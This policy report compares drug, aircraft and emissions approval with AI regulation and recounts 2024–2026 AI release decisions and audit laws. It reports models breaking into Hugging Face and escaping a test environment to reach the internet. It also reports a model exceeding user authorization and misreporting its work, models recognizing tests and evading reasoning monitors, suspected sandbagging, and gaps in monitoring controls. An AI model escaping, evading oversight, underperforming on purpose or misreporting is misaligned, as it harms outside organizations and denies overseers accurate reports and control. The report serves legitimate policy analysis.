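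A public AI evaluator would face similar pressure if its budget depended on working quickly or if an unfinished test counted as a pass. Today the pressure falls mostly on evaluators whose schedule depends on the developer's launch date. A regulator with its own deadline would at least have a reason to finish. The law could allow extensions when a test reveals something unexpected, and require the agency to publish how often it uses them.

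The default outcome when a review deadline passes can matter more than the length of the review. In 1960, American law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly declared the application for thalidomide incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it.

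### Approval powers compared

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and trials are the main way doctors can tell effective medicines from useless ones. Certified aviation became so safe that two crashes of a new model within five months were extraordinary. So the failures above happened under regimes that prevented a great deal of harm. AI law lacks several of the powers and methods that made this possible.

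| Regime | Can an agency block the first sale? | What counts as passing | Who investigates failures | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, United States | Yes | Emissions below a limit in a standard test | The EPA and California's air regulator | Loss of certification, recalls, fines |
| Aircraft, United States | Yes | Compliance with detailed design rules, shown by analysis and flight tests | An independent safety board | Grounding, lawsuits |
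| Medicines, United States | Yes | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, mainly from trials | The FDA | Withdrawal, lawsuits |
| Frontier AI, European Union | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later | No common pass mark | The Commission | Withdrawal, fines of up to 3 percent of turnover |
| Frontier AI, California and New York | No | The developer's own safety framework | No dedicated accident investigator | Fines of $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York; lawsuits |

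The power to refuse approval changes the calculation in Becker's rule. A developer that skips a required test under California law can still sell its model and perhaps pay a fine later. If it needed approval, it couldn't legally sell the model without the test, and everyone could see if it did so anyway, so the size of the fine would matter much less. Volkswagen withstood 18 months of questions but confessed when the agencies withheld approval for its next models.

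Requiring approval also delays good products along with bad ones and favors large companies that can afford the process. It gives companies more reason to game the test, because they can't sell the product without passing. Volkswagen and Boeing both went to great lengths to satisfy regulators who could have kept their products off the market. An AI approval agency that relied on published tests, or on results from the developer's staff, would invite the same behavior with more money at stake.

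An agency also needs an accepted way to test what it approves. A drug trial randomly assigns patients to the new drug or an alternative and counts how many in each group recover or suffer harm. Experts broadly agree on this method, even when they dispute a particular trial. Nobody can yet run an equivalent trial to find out whether an AI model will help cause a catastrophe that has never occurred. A regulator could refuse to approve a model that fails a clear test, for example by giving working instructions for a known weapon. For dangers that are harder to measure, its refusals would depend on judgment, and developers would challenge them in court.

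Aviation regulators learned much of what they measure from accidents. In 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after two of its batteries had caught fire. The planes returned to service three and a half months later, after Boeing had enclosed the battery in a metal box. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigated one of the fires, on a parked plane in Boston. It blamed Boeing for a design that did not contain the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice the flaw. By contrast, outside investigators needed OpenAI's invitation to examine the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

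Liability also works better for aircraft than for AI. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a part or a decision, and the victims' families know whom to sue. A criminal who causes harm with AI may have used several models and left few records, so victims may never learn which developer to blame. Compulsory investigations of AI incidents would make lawsuits more practical by establishing the facts.

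An accident investigator would probably be the easiest of these missing elements to create first. It would need legal access to models, records and staff, but not an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, because it would investigate what had already happened. Its findings could help regulators decide what an approval test should measure.

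## How AI developers have made release decisions under commercial pressure

Unlike carmakers and aircraft makers, AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to test, how long to test it and whether a bad result should delay a launch. From 2024 to early 2026, several shortened tests, published results late or rewrote their own safety promises. Later in 2026, after models under test broke into other organizations' computers, some developers paused training, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release.

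### Shortened tests and late system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before those tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the newspaper's sources said. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In the model's system card, OpenAI rated the overall risk as medium, which was low enough for release under its own rules. The rating offers some reassurance about GPT-4o, but hurried tests are less likely to find a danger.

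In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said they had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, publicly supported part of this account that month, writing that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. OpenAI answered that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

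Automation is a fair explanation for shorter testing periods when the tests have fixed questions, which a computer can run overnight. It helps less with an open-ended search for new dangers, because skilled people need time to try things. If a team has a 3 percent chance each day of discovering a hidden ability, it has a 19 percent chance of finding it within a week and an 84 percent chance within 60 days.

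Some system cards also appeared long after the models they described, and one model never got a card at all.

| Model | Release | System card | Delay | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days | It had not cut corners on safety |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days | The release was experimental |
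| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days | A safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

Google said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Customers could use the "experimental" version in the meantime, so the label affected the documentation more than it affected the risk.

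Writing up a test costs very little compared with training a model, so expense probably does not explain the delays in reporting. Either the tests were unfinished at launch or the report was a low priority, and outsiders could not tell which.

### Safety frameworks under pressure

Safety frameworks are supposed to prevent hasty decisions by setting the rules before a launch is at stake. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these rules once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several later cases. It draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group openly critical of the industry, but many of the facts come from the companies' own documents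 and replies.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for programming. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was its first model rated High for hacking ability. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, seemed to require safeguards at that rating in case the model itself acted against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven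 Adler, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

The same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. It then added that it had run further tests and found the model safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that customers had been using this newer model all week, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

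All three disputes were about whether a rule covered a particular product. They resemble Boeing's case, in which employees avoided calling MCAS new. In each dispute, the developer both wrote and interpreted the rule, and nobody outside the company could settle the question before the launch.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also said that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

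A reasonable argument for this exception is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, holding back an equally capable one prevents less harm, and the developer still loses customers. But a second model may reach different people or be better at different parts of an attack. The exception also makes it harder to slow a race by committing to caution, because rivals can see from OpenAI's framework that it may cut its safeguards if they cut theirs.

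### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further than the other frameworks because it required the company to pause if a model reached a specified level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. The policy had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

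Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because admitting to those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

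Karnofsky's point applies to any rule that attaches serious consequences to a bad test result, including an approval law. Dropping the pledge may make it easier for Anthropic's evaluators to report honestly, but an honest warning no longer automatically leads to a delay. An outside evaluator with no stake in the launch could reduce the pressure without removing the consequence.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. According to Gallagher, the framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic had supported SB 53, and its lawyers may have promised little because the law encourages companies to do so.

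Gallagher concludes that audits would achieve little on their own, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would probably find that it had complied. She wants someone other than the developers to write the standards, as in American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal agency oversees it. The policy writer Dean Ball sees the freedom in SB 53 as a possible strength, because AI changes too quickly for officials to define good practice. The accounting model partly addresses his concern, since officials would not write the technical rules. But accountants had worked with company accounts for decades before they agreed on standards, while AI evaluators have only a few years of experience with frontier models.

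### Grades for voluntary promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 percent on that promise, and 11 of them scored zero.

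Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed, so a company can receive a zero because its security is poor or because it has not disclosed good security. The method also rewards companies for complying on paper. OpenAI earned the highest score although its staff had complained to newspapers about rushed tests, and scores based on public documents usually won't reflect such complaints.

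The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. These grades depend more on the panel's judgment than Wang and colleagues' scores do. Both scorecards put OpenAI near the top and show wide differences between companies, which is a reason not to treat "the industry" as a single actor. Neither scorecard shows whether promises changed what companies did, because a careful company may promise what it would have done anyway.

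### Two training pauses at OpenAI

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI found early signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for hacking ability, the highest in its framework. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on models meant for release. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Sam Altman explained that the models were improving faster than expected and that OpenAI had promised to step in if its safety work fell behind.

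According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and many tasks had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to safer systems. The new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing used for the monitored activity. OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation was false.

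OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after it had first warned of the possible Critical rating. The company had pledged to pause development at this level until it could build better controls. OpenAI says it then built them, but the company itself decided whether they were good enough.

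On September 20, 17 days after the launch began, another OpenAI model, a research model meant to work offline, got out of its test environment and found a way to contact a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That appears to be well over the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced in August, unless an exception applied.

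OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It used teams of AI agents to search for escape routes before it resumed on October 1. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and other weaknesses that let them leave their restricted environments and reach the internet, according to an OpenAI statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these and cut off internet access. It said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors.

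The repairs were therefore real, and would have been harder to make during training. But OpenAI did not announce until October 23 that training had resumed three weeks earlier, so nobody outside the company could object beforehand. METR and Redwood Research, which had tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026, reported a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organizations had not verified this.

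### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model had sometimes gone beyond what users authorized without asking, and had failed to report its actions accurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that there is a trade-off in safety and alignment. The model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

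OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 50 days after the announcement and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. At the time, OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI charged developers 20 percent less for the new model than for GPT-6 Astra. The delay ended while competition for customers and investors was intense, though the timing does not prove OpenAI's motive.

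OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, included unfavorable results. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also less resistant to manipulation in early tests, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

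The omitted obstacles resemble one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. However, the system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, and the withheld model may have been much worse. GPT-6.2 scored about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests, including tests on long independent tasks. A reasonable reading is that OpenAI corrected enough of the problem to meet its own standard, then released a model that was still worse than GPT-6 in one relevant respect. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard stayed the same.

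In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly but doubts that its monitoring will keep working as models get better at evading it. He also points out that OpenAI's own biology tests suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while outside evaluators at Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognized some tests and deliberately underperformed, although a difference between the tests could also explain the gap.

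OpenAI gave up some usefulness to protect outsiders. In one internal test on recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with tighter default limits. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted these limits obstruct some legitimate security research and make the new models less helpful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted work. OpenAI thus complied in substance with a rule it had set for itself, though it still released the model.

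### What made developers stop

Anthropic and Meta also reported slowing down. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had also broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

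| Decision in 2026 | Stated reason | Duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, announced in August | The Hugging Face break-in and a possible Critical rating | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Release of GPT-6 Astra from September 3 |
| Anthropic pauses some training, announced in August | Security and alignment | Several weeks | Not reported |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Training without internet access |
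| Meta delays a Muse model, reported in September | Safety and security | Not disclosed | Not reported |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Permanent so far | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra after 50 days |

An incident came before every training pause in the table. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion and reported it to the police by the time OpenAI realized that its models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet. The company faced possible lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. It also had a direct interest in containing the models, because a model that can leave its test environment can damage the developer's own systems or expose its secrets. Since securing the training computers also protects the developer, it is weaker evidence that a developer would give up revenue to prevent harm that falls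 only on outsiders.

It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 for safety or commercial reasons. A business that lets a model handle its accounts does not want it to exceed its instructions and then misdescribe what it did. Customers would have noticed, and some would have left. Bloomberg quotes OpenAI as saying that the model was not as good as the company wanted in these respects. That could describe a safety problem or a product that was not ready, and it was probably both.

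Reputation can also make safety profitable. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertised the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned." In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards had gone beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the British government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Both findings can be true because the tests used different situations. A company that competes on safety will advertise the test it does well on, so customers need results from tests the company did not design.

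The American government also imposed delays. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers. Commercial pressure was unlikely to override such orders. Nolan describes a process with few rules and little transparency, so developers could hardly have known in advance which results would block a launch. An equally binding published standard would give them more reason to build safeguards early.

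### Why developers ask for rules

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It asked the American government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down now. By September Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slower pace. The usual explanation is that a company that slowed down would fall behind its rivals unless a verified common rule bound them too.

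The same rule could protect the companies that are ahead. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Many of these open models are Chinese and much cheaper to use. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American officials about them, and OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, believes many of the safety concerns are genuine but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel." Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, thinks the calls for a slower pace come from both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety."

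Mozilla's estimate shows how hard it is to separate commercial motives from safety motives. If the leading American companies stopped for four months and open-weight developers did not, the gap between them would close. A company that cared only about profit would therefore insist that everyone join the slowdown, but so would one that cared only about safety, because a pause that left out capable rivals would not remove the danger.

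OpenAI's support for a restriction is more informative when the restriction would burden OpenAI itself. Limits on chip exports to China mainly burden its competitors, so its support for them is weak evidence that it would accept limits on itself. Permanent outside evaluators inside the company would burden OpenAI directly, as its training pauses did. It probably would not have stopped its own training for 11 days if it had wanted only to handicap its rivals. But it did so after an embarrassing escape, when continuing could have harmed it more than pausing.

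A developer may sincerely want competitors to follow a common rule while its lawyers minimize its own obligations, as Anthropic's lawyers seem to have done under SB 53.

How much a rule protects large companies depends on its design. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million a year. The main duties in California and New York avoid much of this problem because they begin at $500 million in yearly revenue. A rule that required every developer to be able to withdraw its models would be harder on open-weight companies, which cannot recall files that people have already downloaded, but it would also address a real difference in risk, since users can remove an open model's refusals. A rule should therefore not be rejected just because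 it would benefit OpenAI, but someone other than OpenAI should write it.

Other leaders have the opposite commercial interest. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, want AI development to go ahead at full speed, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Von Thun's argument about conflicts of interest also applies to them.

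### What outsiders cannot see

Most evidence about rushed tests comes from employees who spoke anonymously, and employees have reason to be careful. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It had suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and its security staff examined their phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three had raised concerns about possible new designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand.

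Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI denies this. It said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the evidence from that investigation. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to outsiders, and fewer leaks would make OpenAI look more careful even if nothing else changed.

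Inviting outside reviewers does not fully solve this problem. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from the pilot review. Anthropic has promised METR access much like an employee's, but not to its model designs, which it considers too likely to leak.

The record also leaves out models that developers quietly abandoned. Suppose a developer builds 10 models and gets worrying test results for five. It drops three of these without telling anyone and rushes the other two to market, where leaks later expose the haste. The developer acted cautiously in three of the five cases, but outsiders see only seven releases, two of them rushed, and conclude that it gave in to commercial pressure every time a test went badly. The record can also overstate caution, because a company can claim it sacrificed a model for safety when the model was weak or late for ordinary reasons.

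OpenAI appears often in this evidence partly because its incidents became public and it then published a lot about them. A developer that hid a similar escape would have a cleaner record. There are too few companies to correct for this statistically, and there is no similar group of developers without competitors to compare them with.

Comparing 2024 with 2026 doesn't isolate the effect of commercial pressure either. By 2026 the models were far more capable and their escapes had harmed other organizations, so a developer had more reason to stop than it had with GPT-4o. By the time of the pauses, SB 53 had also taken effect and the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers, so developers faced some legal risk even when they called their pauses voluntary.

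## What the first AI audit and disclosure laws have changed

New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits of some hiring software since July 2023, two and a half years before California's SB 53 took effect. Researchers and state auditors have examined how well the New York law works. It addresses discrimination rather than catastrophes, and it binds ordinary employers, who mostly buy their software from vendors. But like the laws for frontier developers, it leaves the regulated company to judge whether a rule applies to it.

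### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an outside auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and notify applicants.

The main calculation is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated anything under 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

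For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because an employer without one may be breaking the law, may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. The rate would be 90 percent if 20 of the employers used covered software and 9 percent if 200 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer complied.

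The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives 30 percent of the weight to a software score, 35 percent to the résumé and 35 percent to an interview, the law doesn't apply, even though the score can decide who gets the job. An employer can also say that its recruiters make up their own minds, and outsiders have no way to check.

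Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them and withheld their audits. If 40 employers commissioned audits and the 22 with low ratios withheld theirs, the public would see only the 18 audits with higher ratios.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out some periods of past data if the summary discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also found problems with the reliability of the data and with the groups that the required tests cover. They work for a firm that sells auditing software, so they have a commercial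 interest in more demanding audits, but the gaps they describe are easy to see in the law, which requires ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, for instance, but not by age or disability.

### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. According to RiskTemplate's employer guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible noncompliance that the agency had missed, while the agency had found only one.

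The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists faulty handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. A statement from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Complaints from job applicants were unlikely to expose these employers, since many applicants never learned that software had screened them.

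The weak point is detection rather than the size of the fines. The city can charge up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of violations could cost an employer over $500,000. But if all 17 of the Comptroller's findings were real violations, the agency caught one in 18 among companies it was already examining. At that rate, the expected penalty for a full year of violations is about $30,000 for an employer under examination and close to zero for one the agency has never examined.

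Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More checks would help, but an inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website still has to prove how the employer uses its software. If every large employer had to declare whether it uses such a tool and how much weight the score carries, failing to declare would be a violation.

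Local Law 144 has produced some documents and probably some tests that wouldn't otherwise have taken place, because a few employers now calculate impact ratios every year. The law was meant to get employers to drop or repair biased tools, but there is no good evidence on whether any have done so as a result.

### What SB 53 added to the public record

The scope of SB 53 is less of a problem because the state can check a developer's revenue and the frontier developers are well known. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that officials can enforce. Most frontier developers had already published safety frameworks before the law, so its first year tests how much making those commitments enforceable adds.

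Developers may be publishing reports sooner. SB 53 requires them to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. Some system cards were late or missing in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 OpenAI published the cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6.2 on the day of release. This is consistent with the law having an effect, but two cards are a small sample, and OpenAI had also published GPT-5's card on launch day in August 2025, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think without initially publishing a new model card.

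Meeting a reporting deadline reveals little about what the developer did before writing the report. Nobody outside the companies appears to have shown that SB 53 led to a longer test, an additional outside evaluator or a later release. The developers attributed their 2026 pauses and delays to incidents and test results.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues) argues that California's early choices in implementing SB 53, including how detailed a framework must be, will shape for years how the state manages AI risk. A developer can now satisfy the law with a fairly general document. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summarized the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", describe it honestly and don't violate it. Within weeks of the law taking effect, his group accused OpenAI of failing to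 meet that requirement.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) states that this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes safeguards against misuse, including training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to send suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full access for outside software, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and set up a separate program for vetted security professionals.

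The Midas Project's complaint concerned a different danger, that the model itself might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide its capabilities. A filter that blocks criminals does not prevent such behavior. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required special safeguards against it in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

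OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it had clarified the ambiguous wording in the system card. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

The reply depends on two claims that are both open to doubt, one of them about what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Even if OpenAI had always intended the narrower rule, it explained this in a document it published with the model, after deciding to launch. Anyone who had relied on the framework alone would have expected the safeguards.

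The other claim concerns the model's autonomy, which OpenAI could judge only by substitute tests. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in tests of autonomous work. When nobody can measure an ability well, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed safeguards under a rule that requires them unless the developer can rule the ability out, but not under one that requires them only once the developer has found the ability. Anthropic took the stricter approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

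The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed. That could mean the office accepted OpenAI's reading, thought the case too hard to win, was still building up its staff, or is still investigating. In an interview that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta described plans for a program to strengthen his office's AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

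The GPT-5.3-Codex case resembles that of the employers in New York. OpenAI was plainly subject to the law, but it decided for itself whether the condition in its own rule was met. Outsiders can at least debate this case more easily, because OpenAI had to publish both the rule and the test results.

### Do developers write weaker promises once the law enforces them?

If the state prosecutes a developer for breaking an ambitious promise, other developers' lawyers will remove similar promises. If it never prosecutes, developers can break their promises without penalty. Either way, a law that enforces only what developers choose to write has trouble making them safer. The state could address this by setting minimum contents, but it gave up the quickest way to do so. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General make detailed rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains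 that the final version replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature.

The theory is persuasive, but the dates of the main changes support it only in part.

| Date | Document | What changed | Relation to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Five months before Newsom signed the law |
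| Shortly before January 2026 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them | Written to satisfy the law |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex system card | OpenAI limits a safeguard rule to models with long-range autonomy | Five weeks after the law took effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause | After the law took effect, but in a voluntary policy |

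OpenAI's exception for rivals came before SB 53, so it can't be a response to that law, although an earlier bill had shown what legislators might do. Anthropic probably didn't drop its promise to pause mainly for fear of an SB 53 fine, because the promise was in a voluntary policy.

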